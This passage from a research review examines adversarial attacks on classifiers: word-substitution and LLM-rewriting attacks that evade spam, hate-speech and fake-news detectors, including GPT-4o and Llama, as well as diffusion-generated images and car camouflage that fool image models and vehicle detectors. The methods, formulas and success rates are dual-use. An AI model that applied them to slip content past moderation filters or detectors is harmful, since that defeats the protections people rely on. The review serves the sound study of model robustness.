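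Using GeneticAttack's search recovered almost none of the success lost to the strict limits, though it succeeds slightly more often than TextFooler's greedy search under the same limits. The two searches produced examples of similar quality under the strict limits. Readers rated how well the examples preserved meaning at 4.11 for GeneticAttack's search and 4.06 for TextFooler's, and both changed about 11% of the words.

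### Which limit does the damage

Morris and colleagues then removed the adjusted attack's limits one at a time. The table shows the resulting success rates.

| Dataset | All limits | No grammar check | No sentence limit | No word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 13.9% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 5.3% | 5.8% | 22.9% | 74.6% |
| Short film reviews | 10.6% | 11.6% | 28.7% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | 7.2% | 9.0% | 31.2% | 69.8% |
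| MNLI | 14.3% | 15.4% | 44.4% | 82.7% |

The limit on word similarity, which requires the new words to mean the same as the old ones, accounts for 42 to 73 points of the loss in attack success, and the grammar check accounts for less than 2. An attacker who needed the text to be grammatical but not to keep its meaning might therefore lose very little.

However, these figures don't isolate how much requiring good grammar reduces attack success. The grammar check acts only on substitutes that have already passed two strict similarity limits, so it has few left to reject. It also misses many errors.

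### Why bad substitutes pass the filters

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested the grammar checker LanguageTool on news items in which it had found no mistakes. They put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into a wrong form, such as the wrong tense or number, and LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors per item.

Similarity limits make this weakness worse. Chiang and Lee found that other forms of a word tend to have higher embedding similarity to it than true synonyms do, so raising the threshold removes synonyms before it removes wrong verb endings. The adjusted TextFooler often changes only the form of a word, and the grammar checker misses many of the resulting errors. The attack still succeeds on 5% to 15% of inputs, but some of these successes aren't fully natural, so requiring naturalness may reduce attack success slightly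 more than Morris and colleagues measured. The errors mostly leave the meaning intact, which fits the good ratings for meaning.

Chiang and Lee found larger problems with meaning in attacks with looser limits. They examined 26,600 substitutions by PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. Only about 20% were synonyms in the sense the sentence required, and 75% matched a different sense of the word. For example, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", which works for a travel agent's advice but not for a film review.

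The other sources of substitutes did worse. Among 30 candidates for a word, the embeddings that TextFooler uses supplied an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense. BERT supplied 0.08 with the word masked and 0.14 with the word visible. WordNet is a strict standard, since a word outside its synonym list can still fit a sentence, and Chiang and Lee did not have people check the candidates that WordNet excluded. Even so, the attacks depend mostly on their filters to preserve meaning.

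The similarity filters are poorly suited to screening out bad substitutions. Word similarity distinguished synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but it was little better than chance at distinguishing synonyms for the right sense of a word from synonyms for a wrong one. Similarity scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder did not distinguish antonyms from synonyms at all. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in a news item, antonyms lowered its similarity to the original by about as much as synonyms did. Even with random common words, similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, and many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower.

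Garg and Ramakrishnan had noticed a milder case of the same problem. The encoder gave BAE's texts with both replacements and insertions higher similarity scores than those with replacements alone, but human annotators found the texts with both less natural and judged their sentiment less accurately.

### Treating likeness as a second goal

A filter gives only a yes or no, so an attack has no reason to prefer a very natural example to one that barely passes. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, made likeness to the original part of what the attack tries to achieve. Their attack, HydraText, gives each set of substitutions $S$ three scores:

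$$f_1(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the victim's label changes} \\ 1 - P(x', y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad f_2(S) = -|S| \qquad f_3(S) = \cos\big(E(x'), E(x)\big)$$

Here $P(x', y)$ is the victim's confidence in the correct label $y$ for the altered text $x'$, $|S|$ is the number of changed words, and $E$ is the Universal Sentence Encoder. HydraText tries to maximize all three objectives.

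The search starts from the unaltered text and keeps a collection of versions in which none equals or beats another on both of the first two scores. In each round it picks a version at random and makes three new ones from it: one with an additional word replaced, one with an original word restored, and one with a substitute exchanged for another. A new version joins the collection if no existing one beats it, and the search then removes any version that the new one equals or beats on both scores. It uses sentence similarity to break ties.

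HydraText gives the same $f_1$ to all versions that fool the victim model, however confident the model is in its wrong answer. After its first success, HydraText therefore keeps looking for a version that still fools the model but changes fewer words, or changes the same number with higher similarity to the original. TextFooler stops at the first success and never undoes a change.

The table shows results for BERT on AG News, where the task is to sort news items by topic. Perplexity comes from the language model GPT-2, and lower values mean more predictable text.

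| Attack | Success | Words changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneticAttack | 34.78% | 12.75% | 355.2 |
| TextFooler | 57.54% | 12.87% | 360.3 |
| Particle swarm | 66.38% | 13.56% | 387.0 |
| HydraText | 75.04% | 11.72% | 218.6 |

The particle swarm attack is the fairest comparison because it draws substitutes from the same source as HydraText. HydraText did better on every measure on this dataset and used about a quarter as many queries. On other datasets the two often had nearly equal success rates, but HydraText's examples were always closer to the originals.

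Despite these results, requiring naturalness can still lower attack success. HydraText favors similarity to the original text but doesn't require it, so its candidate pool stays as large as before. If the only version that fools the victim model is a poor match, HydraText will return it, whereas a strict filter would reject it and the attack would fail.

Human ratings suggest that this happens fairly often. Liu and colleagues had five film fans judge examples from attacks on BERT's classification of short film reviews. The study compared HydraText with the particle swarm attack and with GADe, a genetic attack that uses only the victim's predicted label. On the naturalness scale, 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "more like human-written".

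| Attack | Sentiment unchanged for readers | Naturalness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GADe | 62.96% | 2.96 |
| Particle swarm | 66.67% | 3.18 |
| HydraText | 77.78% | 3.59 |

More than a fifth of HydraText's examples were therefore invalid. If each method's invalid share held for all its successes, HydraText's success rate on these reviews would drop from 86.12% to about 67%, and the particle swarm's from 84.59% to about 56%. Only five people rated the examples, compared with 378 in the later survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, and the five didn't rate TextFooler. But single examples show the difference in quality. In a review that called a film "as saccharine as it is disposable", HydraText replaced "disposable" with "expendable", while the particle swarm replaced it with "convenient".

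Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, combine similar goals in an attack for a harder setting, where the attacker sees only the victim's label and can make few queries. LBA begins with a randomly altered text that already fools the victim and then changes one word at a time. Like MHM for variable names, it decides at random whether to accept a change, with better candidates more likely to get through. Part of a candidate's score is its quality,

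$$Q = \lambda_1 \mathbb{S} + \lambda_2 \mathbb{C} + \lambda_3 \mathbb{G} + \lambda_4 \mathbb{P},$$

where $\mathbb{S}$ is sentence similarity, $\mathbb{C}$ the reduction in changed words since the start, $\mathbb{G}$ a check for new grammar errors and $\mathbb{P}$ a perplexity term. The $\lambda$s are weights.

The attacker can compute all four without the victim model, so LBA can save queries by discarding unnatural candidates before testing them. Guo and colleagues report that LBA outperformed earlier label-only attacks on six models, including BERT and GPT-4o. However, LBA measures similarity and grammar with the Universal Sentence Encoder and LanguageTool, the two tools whose blind spots Chiang and Lee had documented.

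### Rewriting whole messages

Large language models can classify text from a written instruction, without special training, and they can also rewrite it. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used them both as classifiers and to attack those classifiers. One model rewrote a message over several rounds until the classifier misclassified it, while another scored how close the new version was to the original. The classifiers were GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both released in 2024.

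Small edits no longer worked on these models. An earlier method that used typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrases fooled them on at most 1.15% of inputs in any task. The table shows how often full rewriting succeeded and what share of the successful rewrites got past a perplexity filter. The filter flags unusually unpredictable text and was set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine messages.

| Task | GPT-4o: success | GPT-4o: passed filter | Llama: success | Llama: passed filter |
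|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 51.51% | 100.00% | 63.54% | 98.36% |
| Other spam | 47.36% | 97.78% | 61.28% | 91.21% |
| Hate speech | 96.81% | 95.60% | 98.88% | 98.86% |
| Toxic comments | 75.00% | 97.26% | 86.00% | 98.86% |
| Fake news | 65.48% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

Requiring fluency, as measured by this filter, would lower attack success by at most about 5 points, on the second spam dataset with Llama, and usually by 2 points or less. The loss could be smaller still, because an attacker could rewrite a rejected message and try again.

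The rewrites did not always preserve the original meaning. Sultana and colleagues looked through them and found that hateful and toxic messages had often become less aggressive. A rewrite that is no longer hateful isn't a valid adversarial example. In spam, the rewriting model often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. A real spammer could put them back, but the classifier might then label the message differently. The model also added invented scenarios to some fake news items, and these rewrites still received high similarity scores.

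Part of the problem was that the attack could exploit a weakness in the scoring model. With a simpler version of the attack on Llama, many rewritten spam messages were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them, yet Llama scored them as very similar. The sentence encoders used in older attacks had the same exploitable weakness.

Sultana and colleagues also gave the successful rewrites to classifiers that had played no part in the attack. These classifiers misjudged 68% to 100% of the rewrites, depending on the task, and they misjudged all of the rewritten hate speech. Sultana and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack transfers to unknown models. One would also expect this result if many of the rewrites were no longer hateful, because any good classifier would then call them harmless.

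Fluent rewriting therefore lets attacks produce grammatical, predictable text with less loss of success, but at least some of the rewrites now fail because they change the meaning. How many is unclear without human labels. If nine out of ten successful hate-speech rewrites against GPT-4o were invalid, the remaining success rate would be just under 10%, about what the adjusted TextFooler achieved against BERT. If only half were invalid, it would be 48%, and rewriting would be a much stronger attack than strict word substitution, although the two experiments used different models and tasks.

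Adversarial text can be made more fluent without losing meaning. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's study, annotators found BAE's replacements more natural than TextFooler's and also identified the original sentiment more often (85.2% against 79.1% on one dataset). But BAE changed only single words and kept the rest of the sentence. A model that rewrites a whole message can change its tone, omit its purpose or add new claims, and a perplexity filter won't detect these changes.

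## Experiments on image models: from small pixel changes to generated pictures

An attacker has more ways to alter a picture than a text, because every pixel can change slightly. Against an ordinary image classifier, an attacker can keep the changes very small and still succeed almost every time. Attacks that make larger but plausible changes, such as new colours or an entirely new picture, can therefore hardly raise the success rate. They succeed more often than small changes do against models the attacker has no access to, but partly because they change what the picture shows.

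### Attacks inside a norm bound

The standard attack of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats the one-step attack behind the panda picture in small steps and corrects the result after each one:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^k + a \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^k, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $J$ is the model's loss and $a$ the step size. $\Pi_\epsilon$ returns any pixel value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original to the nearest edge of the allowed range. With a bound of 8/255, a pixel value that started at 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108.

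A looser bound can never lower the highest achievable success rate, by the subset inequality. The drop in that rate when the bound tightens from 8/255 to 4/255 depends on how many pictures need a change between those two sizes before the model gets them wrong.

For ordinary classifiers, the attack success rate is close to its maximum at a bound of 8/255. In *AdvDiff*, Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) ran AutoAttack, a package of several norm-bounded attacks, at this bound against the classifier ResNet-50. It succeeded on 95.1% of pictures, so a looser bound could have added at most 4.9 points. Against a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples from PGD, AutoAttack succeeded on 56.2%, so a looser bound could have added up to 43.8 points.

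### Changes of colour and lightness

Brightening a whole photograph by 20 steps out of 255 moves every pixel two and a half times as far as a bound of 8/255 allows, but the result looks like the same scene taken with a longer exposure.

In *ALA*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022) used this freedom for a white-box attack that changes only the lightness of a picture. To raise its success rate, the attack can alter the relationship between light and shade without a fixed limit. A penalty based on the range and distribution of light steers it towards natural results. Huang and colleagues objected to small pixel changes because denoising can remove them and they are hard to reproduce in the physical world. They tested the attack on ImageNet and on Places-365, a collection of photographs of scenes.

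A penalty is less strict than a naturalness constraint. Like HydraText's preference for similar wording, it favours natural results, but it presumably still allows a strangely lit picture if no more natural one fools the model.

Natural Color Fool, an attack that recolours photographs with the help of a library of colour distributions, moves the pixels even further. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, measured this with the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

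$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{e},$$

where $e$ is the root-mean-square change per pixel value. Natural Color Fool's PSNR of 15.0 corresponds to a typical change of about 45 steps, compared with 16 for the version of PGD in the same test.

Recolouring fooled the attacked model less often than PGD did. The gap was 3 to 8 percentage points across four models in Huang and Tang's experiment, and 25 to 46 points across three models in *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025). Each attack can try images that the other can't, so these gaps don't measure how much success an attack loses by keeping images natural. They may just reflect that a colour attack can't alter shapes or fine texture.

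### How a diffusion model generates an adversarial picture

Most of the recent unrestricted attacks use a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. It is trained to predict the noise that has been added to photographs. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over hundreds of steps.

With $x_t$ for the picture when $t$ steps remain, one denoising step is

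$$\bar{x}_{t-1} = c_t\,(x_t - b_t\, n_t) + \sigma_t z_t.$$

Here $n_t$ is the noise that the model predicts, given a label such as "tiger". The number $b_t$ sets how much of that noise to remove, and $c_t$ slightly rescales the result. Both come from a fixed schedule for the amount of noise at each step. The last term adds a little fresh random noise $z_t$, scaled by $\sigma_t$.

AdvDiff, Dai and colleagues' attack, follows each such step with a push towards a wrong label $y_a$:

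$$\tilde{x}_{t-1} = \bar{x}_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2\, s\, \nabla \log p_f(y_a \mid \bar{x}_{t-1}),$$

where $p_f$ is the victim model's probability for that label and $s$ sets the strength of the push. The attacker needs the victim's gradients, so this is a white-box attack.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The attacker wants a picture that the denoising step could plausibly produce and that the victim would label $y_a$:

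$$p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, y_a) \propto p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)\; p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1}).$$

The possible results of a denoising step follow a bell curve with variance $\sigma_t^2$. Over the small range these results cover, the logarithm of the victim's probability is roughly a straight line. Multiplying the bell curve by that probability therefore keeps its shape and moves its centre by $\sigma_t^2$ times the slope of the line. A strength $s$ above 1 moves the centre further than this calculation justifies.

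AdvDiff also adjusts the random noise from which the picture starts. It generates a picture, uses the victim model's output for that picture to change the starting noise, and repeats the process for up to five rounds on ImageNet.

Older attacks altered the input to a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a short list of numbers into a picture in a single pass. Dai and colleagues found that this often distorted the picture or produced an object of the wrong class, which makes the example invalid.

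### Scores for picture quality

A newly generated picture has no original. For that reason, Dai and colleagues consider a clear comparison between norm-bounded and unrestricted attacks impossible. Researchers instead often score a whole collection of pictures against a collection of photographs, usually with the Fréchet inception distance (FID):

$$\text{FID} = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1 C_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

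The Inception classifier turns each picture into a list of features. Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average features of the two collections, $C_1$ and $C_2$ describe how the features vary together, and $\text{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means the collections are more alike.

Three other scores are common:

- The inception score is high if a classifier is confident about each picture and gives varied answers across the collection.
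- LPIPS compares two pictures by the features that a neural network extracts from them. Identical pictures score 0.
- SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small areas in two pictures. Identical pictures score 1.

By these measures, AdvDiff somewhat reduced image quality. The FID rose from 12.3 for the diffusion model's ordinary pictures to 16.2 for AdvDiff's. AdvDiff's success rate on ResNet-50 was 99.8%. For the best GAN attack, the FID rose from 19.3 to 25.4. Both increases were about a third, so AdvDiff's better final score comes mainly from starting with a better generator.

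FID can also mislead, because it depends on the number and choice of pictures as well as on their quality. Collins and colleagues' own attack had an FID of 66.5 with 2,000 pictures and above 230 with only 50. In the same experiment, unaltered ImageNet photographs had an FID of 58.0, while adversarial pictures made with AdvDiff's kind of push had 48.9, which hardly means that the generated pictures were more natural. Dai and colleagues point out that the inception score relies on a classifier, so an attack that transfers to that classifier lowers the score.

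### NatADiff: features from the wrong class

Collins and colleagues give the example of a tiger picture that the victim is meant to label "toilet paper". They argue that a push like AdvDiff's usually produces an ordinary tiger with a faint adversarial pattern, much like PGD's. Dai and colleagues' scores fit this view. AdvDiff's pictures had an SSIM of 0.96 and an LPIPS of 0.03, presumably compared with what the model would have generated without the push. The attack has no norm bound, but its changes may still be small.

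NatADiff, an attack by Collins and colleagues, is designed to add visible features of the wrong class to a picture. They chose this approach because many photographs that models misclassify without any attack have such features. One photograph in the ImageNet-A collection shows a school bus beside snowbanks, and a classifier labels it a snowplough.

At each step, NatADiff does the following:

1. It predicts the noise without a prompt, with the prompt "tiger", and with the prompt "toilet paper and tiger", and combines the three predictions.
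2. It estimates the finished picture, because the victim model never learned to classify noisy ones.
3. It gives the victim several transformed copies of this estimate and averages its answers. A faint pattern that works only in one exact position tends to cancel out, while visible features remain.
4. It pushes the picture towards the wrong label.

The combined prediction is

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t) + (1-\mu)\,\omega\, v_{\text{tiger}} + \mu\,\rho\, v_{\text{both}},$$

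where $\epsilon(x_t)$ is the prediction without a prompt, and each $v$ is the difference that a prompt makes to it. The weights $\omega$ and $\rho$ set how closely the picture follows the prompts. The setting $\mu$ decides how much of the mixed prompt goes in, and Collins and colleagues used 0.2. For part of the process, NatADiff also puts noise back and repeats the denoising up to five times, which gives the diffusion model a chance to repair damage from the push.

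The wrong label can be random or similar in meaning to the right one. On ResNet-50, NatADiff succeeded on 96.9% of pictures with random labels and 99.3% with similar ones. PGD succeeded on 99.4% and took 0.3 seconds per picture, while NatADiff took 103.

Human viewers saw the intended object in 91% of NatADiff's pictures, so some of its successes are not valid adversarial examples. If every invalid picture had been counted as a success, recounting them as failures would lower the success rate for random labels from 96.9% to about 88%.

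### ScoreAdv: keeping the important parts of a photograph

ScoreAdv, Huang and Tang's attack, uses the same push as AdvDiff but can also copy from a reference photograph. A method called ScoreCAM produces a map $m$ of the areas that matter most to the classifier's correct answer. After the push, ScoreAdv blends in those areas from the photograph:

$$x_{t-1} = (1 - m) \odot \tilde{x}_{t-1} + m \odot x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}.$$

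Here $x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}$ is the photograph with noise added to match the current step, and $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For example, the attack could keep the tiger's face close to the photograph while changing the background more freely.

Huang and Tang tested ScoreAdv on 1,000 pictures, one for each ImageNet category. It was slightly more successful than PGD and, judged by two measures of picture quality, more natural. Across four models, its success rate on the attacked model ranged from 88.7% to 100%, compared with 86.4% to 97.5% for PGD. ScoreAdv had an FID of 44.9 against PGD's 72.7, and an SSIM of 0.83 against 0.65.

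The PGD in this comparison was unusually coarse. A bound of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by at most 8 steps, which keeps PSNR at 30.1 or higher. PGD's PSNR was 23.9, so it must have used a much looser bound, unless something else, such as resizing, also altered the pictures. S²I-FGSM, which also adds pixel noise, came much closer to ScoreAdv: its SSIM was also 0.83, and it succeeded on 90.3% to 100% of pictures. ScoreAdv had a better FID but no clear lead in success on the attacked models.

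### A threshold for camouflage on cars

A fairer test of the trade-off changes only the naturalness setting within one attack. *CNCA* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds such a setting to adversarial camouflage, a pattern that covers a car so that vehicle detectors miss or misclassify it. Earlier methods adjusted the pattern pixel by pixel, which gave garish results. CNCA uses a diffusion model to generate the pattern from a prompt such as "yellow black graffiti".

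The prompt reaches the diffusion model as a list of numbers, and CNCA attaches a second list $F$, the adversarial feature. It updates $F$ in small steps:

$$F \leftarrow \text{clip}_{[-\tau,\,\tau]}\big(F + \eta\, g\big),$$

where $g$ is the direction that makes the car harder to detect, and $\eta$ is the step size. The clipping keeps every number in $F$ between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. CNCA thus works like PGD, but the bound applies to the input of the image generator and not to pixels. With a low threshold $\tau$, the prompt has more control over the pattern.

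Lyu and colleagues measured the attack's strength by the detector's average precision, which reflects both how many cars it finds and how many of its detections are right. A lower value means a stronger attack. The detector YOLOv3 scored 0.712 on the car with normal paint and 0.642 on one with a random pattern.

| Threshold $\tau$ | Detector's average precision | Naturalness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
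| 0.1 | 0.606 | 4.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 0.479 | 3.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.481 | 1.46 |
| No limit | 0.520 | 1.71 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 made the pattern much more natural, but the detector did far better against it, and the attack was only slightly stronger than the random pattern.

Raising the threshold above 0.5 weakened the attack and mostly made the patterns look worse, so an attacker would have no reason to do it. Lyu and colleagues describe the threshold as a trade-off throughout, but their figures support this only for the step from 0.1 to 0.5. A higher threshold allows every feature that a lower one does, so the strongest possible camouflage can't have become weaker. The search must have failed to find it, perhaps because there were more possibilities to explore.

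These figures come from one prompt and one detector. People also judged how well the patterns matched the prompt, so the naturalness scores may partly reflect whether the graffiti looked like graffiti rather than whether it looked normal on a car.

Prompts based on natural things, such as snakeskin or zebra stripes, gave a slightly weaker attack than prompts for abstract patterns, such as "colorful camouflage". Average precision was about 0.49 with the abstract prompts and 0.52 with the natural ones, although there were only three of each kind.

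CNCA looked more natural than older camouflage with no apparent loss of attack success. Detectors' precision, which is lower when an attack is stronger, averaged 0.495 across six detectors for CNCA and 0.504 for the strongest rival. People rated CNCA's car as more natural than any of its rivals, though far less natural than one with normal paint. Like CODA's borrowed variable names, CNCA's patterns come from a different candidate pool, so this comparison can't show how much naturalness reduces attack success within either pool. On a 1:12 model car, the camouflage lowered YOLOv3's average precision from 0.705 to 0.363.

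### Do newer attacks escape the trade-off?

AdvDiff, NatADiff and ScoreAdv combine high success with good quality scores. But these results are weak evidence of how much naturalness lowers success on the attacked model, because PGD and AutoAttack already succeed almost every time with small changes. Varying the settings within one attack gives better evidence.

Collins and colleagues varied the strength $s$ of NatADiff's push and generated 50 pictures at each setting. These are the results for ResNet-50, with averages over the eight other models calculated from their figures.

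| Strength of the push | Errors by ResNet-50 | Errors by eight other models | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 33% | 233.5 |
| 50 | 62% | 40% | 242.4 |
| 100 | 86% | 47% | 266.5 |
| 200 | 96% | 63% | 319.0 |

Success rose with every increase in strength, and picture quality fell. Lowering the strength from 200 to 50 improved the FID by 77 points but reduced the success rate by 34 percentage points. The sample was small, with each picture worth two percentage points, but the pattern was similar for the two other victim models. In the main experiments, NatADiff started at a strength of 50 and retried failed pictures at higher strengths, which probably explains its 96.9% success rate.

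Huang and Tang found the same trade-off in ScoreAdv. A stronger push, or more steps with a push, raised the attack's success but could degrade the picture, so they chose settings that balanced success against image quality.

A stronger victim model can also reduce the quality of an attack's pictures. When NatADiff targeted random wrong labels on ViT-H, a large and more accurate classifier, it succeeded on 98.5% of pictures. But many had visible flaws, and their FID was 88.0, worse than the 66.5 for ResNet-50. Collins and colleagues say that the flaws inflated the success rate.

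Collins and colleagues improved both attack success and naturalness, as measured by FID, by raising $\mu$, which controls how much of the wrong class goes into the picture. When they raised it from 0 to 0.5, success on ResNet-50 rose from 95.2% to 98.5%, average success on the other models rose from 47% to 66%, and the FID improved from 67.7 to 61.7. But at high values, some pictures showed both objects, and others showed only the wrong one. If a picture shows only toilet paper, a model that labels it "toilet paper" is correct. Such a picture can look natural, but it isn't a valid adversarial example, and FID doesn't measure validity.

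The success rates are also hard to compare. An attack success rate normally counts only inputs that the model first got right, but a generated picture has no earlier version to check. Collins and colleagues counted every misclassified picture. At the weakest push, ResNet-50 got 38% wrong and the eight other models 33%, although the push was aimed only at ResNet-50. Many of these errors probably came from the mixed prompt, poor pictures or ambiguous class names more than from the push. Running the generator without the push or the mixed prompt would show how many errors it causes by itself.

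Dropping the norm bound seems to help against models trained on norm-bounded attacks. AdvDiff succeeded on 92.4% of pictures against the ResNet-50 trained on PGD's examples, compared with 56.2% for AutoAttack. Some of this difference could again come from ordinary errors, since such training usually makes a classifier less accurate on normal pictures.

### Attackers who see only the label

An attacker without access to gradients may need more queries to make an adversarial image look natural. Some label-only attacks start from a picture that the victim model already misclassifies and gradually move it closer to the original, checking that the model still gets it wrong. The attack succeeds from the start, so the query budget limits only how much it can reduce the visible change.

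In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a decision-based attack can stall if it can only try pictures made by a generator. A generator that makes each picture from $k$ numbers can vary it in at most $k$ independent directions, far fewer than there are pixels. The generator also reproduces the original photograph imperfectly, so the result can look blurry before the attack has changed anything.

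Their attack adds the difference between two generated pictures to the original photograph $x_0$:

$$x' = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_0),$$

where $G$ is the generator, $z_0$ the code for the original and $z$ the altered code. Fine detail in the photograph survives because the generator never has to redraw it. Khine and colleagues prove that the set of all differences between generated pictures has at most $2k$ dimensions. This is an upper limit, and it covers differences between any two pictures. In an attack on one photograph $z_0$ is fixed, so only $z$ can vary and there are still at most $k$ directions. The attack's good results may therefore owe more to keeping the original's detail than to a larger choice of changes.

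For attacks that had to make ResNet-50 give a particular wrong label, the average SSIM was 0.70 after 1,000 queries and 0.96 after 10,000. HSJA, an older attack that works directly on pixels, reached 0.45 and 0.73. More queries made both attacks' pictures more like the originals, so a limit on visible change would most hurt an attacker with a small query budget. The paper compared its attack only with pixel attacks, so the results don't test the claim that using generated pictures alone makes an attack stall.

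### Transfer to other models

An attacker who can't query the victim model can make a picture that fools a similar model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the victim. Small pixel changes transfer badly. The table shows this for pictures that Collins and colleagues made to fool ResNet-50, with averages over eight other models.

| Pictures | Errors by ResNet-50 | Errors by eight other models | FID |
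|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% | 58.0 |
| PGD | 99.4% | 7.3% | not reported |
| Natural Color Fool | 74.8% | 30.0% | 69.7 |
| AdvDiff's kind of push, random label | 99.6% | 31.4% | 48.9 |
| NatADiff, random label | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 |
| NatADiff, similar label | 99.3% | 64.3% | 51.4 |

PGD raised the other models' error rates by less than two percentage points. Its pattern depends on details of ResNet-50 that the other models evidently don't share.

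AdvDiff's kind of push appears to transfer much better, but its 31.4% is close to the other models' 33% error rate at NatADiff's weakest setting. The generated pictures may have caused most of these errors even without any push. In Dai and colleagues' own tests, AdvDiff transferred less well than AutoAttack to two of four models. It fooled Inception on 14.9% of pictures, compared with AutoAttack's 38.6%. A version of AdvDiff that accepted any wrong label transferred better, averaging 53% over the four models instead of 33%, but its FID was worse (22.8 instead of 16.2).

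NatADiff's 51.8% is harder to explain this way. Collins and colleagues also ran it without the transformed copies, which are meant to suppress faint patterns and bring out visible features. Success on ResNet-50 rose slightly, from 96.9% to 98.7%, but average success on the other models fell from 51.8% to 42.4%. Since only this part of the attack changed, this is good evidence that visible features of the wrong class help with transfer. The copies did not improve the pictures overall, since the FID was worse with them (66.5) than without them (56.7).

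Visible features also survive changes to the picture. When the classifier averaged its predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies, attack success on ResNet-50 fell from 99.4% to 14.5% for PGD and from 99.6% to 35.2% for an AdvDiff-style push, but only from 96.9% to 85.7% for NatADiff. However, AutoAttack had a 79.4% success rate under the same test, so surviving it doesn't prove that a picture has visible features of the wrong class.

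The 64.3% for similar labels may overstate the danger. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that many of these mistakes are subtle, such as confusing one breed of dog with a similar one. A generated image may also show a dog with features of both breeds, so even a person might be unsure which label is right.

ScoreAdv's pictures transferred to other models at average rates of 50% to 57%, compared with 19% to 25% for PGD in the same tests. These averages include two models that every attack fooled relatively often, and Huang and Tang's table doesn't give error rates for unaltered pictures. ScoreAdv's pictures made to attack ResNet-50 fooled Inception 46.7% of the time.

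Transfer rates from different papers can't be compared directly. Huang and Tang also list NatADiff, with a success rate of 96.2% on ResNet-50 but 18.7% on Inception. Collins and colleagues report almost the same rate on ResNet-50, but 60.1% on Inception. The two teams may have used different versions of the attack or counted success differently. For example, the rate will be much lower if a transferred picture has to receive the wrong label the attacker chose than if any mistake counts.

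## What people notice: studies with human readers and viewers

Researchers have to ask people whether they would accept a picture or text as genuine, because a good quality score doesn't show this. In the largest study of text attacks, readers suspected most of the altered texts and often disagreed with the original label. At the same norm bound, viewers spotted about a quarter of the altered photographs in one study and more than four fifths in another, probably in large part because the tests worked differently.

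### Nine text attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers for IMDB film reviews, short film reviews and Yelp reviews. The papers that introduced these attacks had used at most six human raters, and two had used none. Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 378 adults, 200 of them through the crowdsourcing site Prolific.

Each participant read ten texts of up to 50 words, one at a time. Five were adversarial and five were unaltered, and nobody saw two versions of the same review. Participants chose a label for each text, rated how clear it was, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. They then read four more adversarial texts and had to find the altered words, knowing how many there were.

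The table gives the results in per cent. The last column is calculated from the first two and explained below.

| Attack | Readers chose the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Altered words found, number known | Kept label and unsuspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 45.3 | 4.8 to 49.4 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 39.4 | 0 to 44.1 |
| Particle swarm | 63.5 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 0 to 31.5 |
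| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 44.3 | 7.2 to 36.1 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 63.7 | 9.3 to 34.5 |
| FGA (a faster GeneticAttack) | 84.2 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 37.7 to 53.5 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 54.7 | 24.4 to 38.5 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 22.9 to 36.1 |
| IGA (another genetic attack) | 87.5 | 59.1 | 57.8 | 28.4 to 40.9 |
| All adversarial texts | 71.86 | 60.33 | 52.38 | 11.53 to 39.67 |
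| Original texts | 88.78 | 21.43 | | 67.35 to 78.57 |

BAE and CLARE both use a language model to fill gaps in the text. Readers suspected their texts less often than average, but agreed with the original label only slightly more often than chance. A word can fit the sentence and still reverse the meaning of a review, as when "bad" replaces "good".

Readers who knew the number of altered words found 52.38% of them. The attacks had changed between a fifth and a quarter of the words in those texts on average, so picking words at random would have found about a fifth to a quarter of the altered ones. When readers didn't know the number, they found 45.28% of the altered words in the texts they had already called computer-altered.

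Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the more words an attack had changed, the more often readers suspected the text and the less clear they found it. They found no such link between the number of changed words and validity, or the share of altered words that readers identified. Readers suspected 86.8% of the adversarial texts whose meaning they rated "not clear" and 25.5% of those they rated "very clear".

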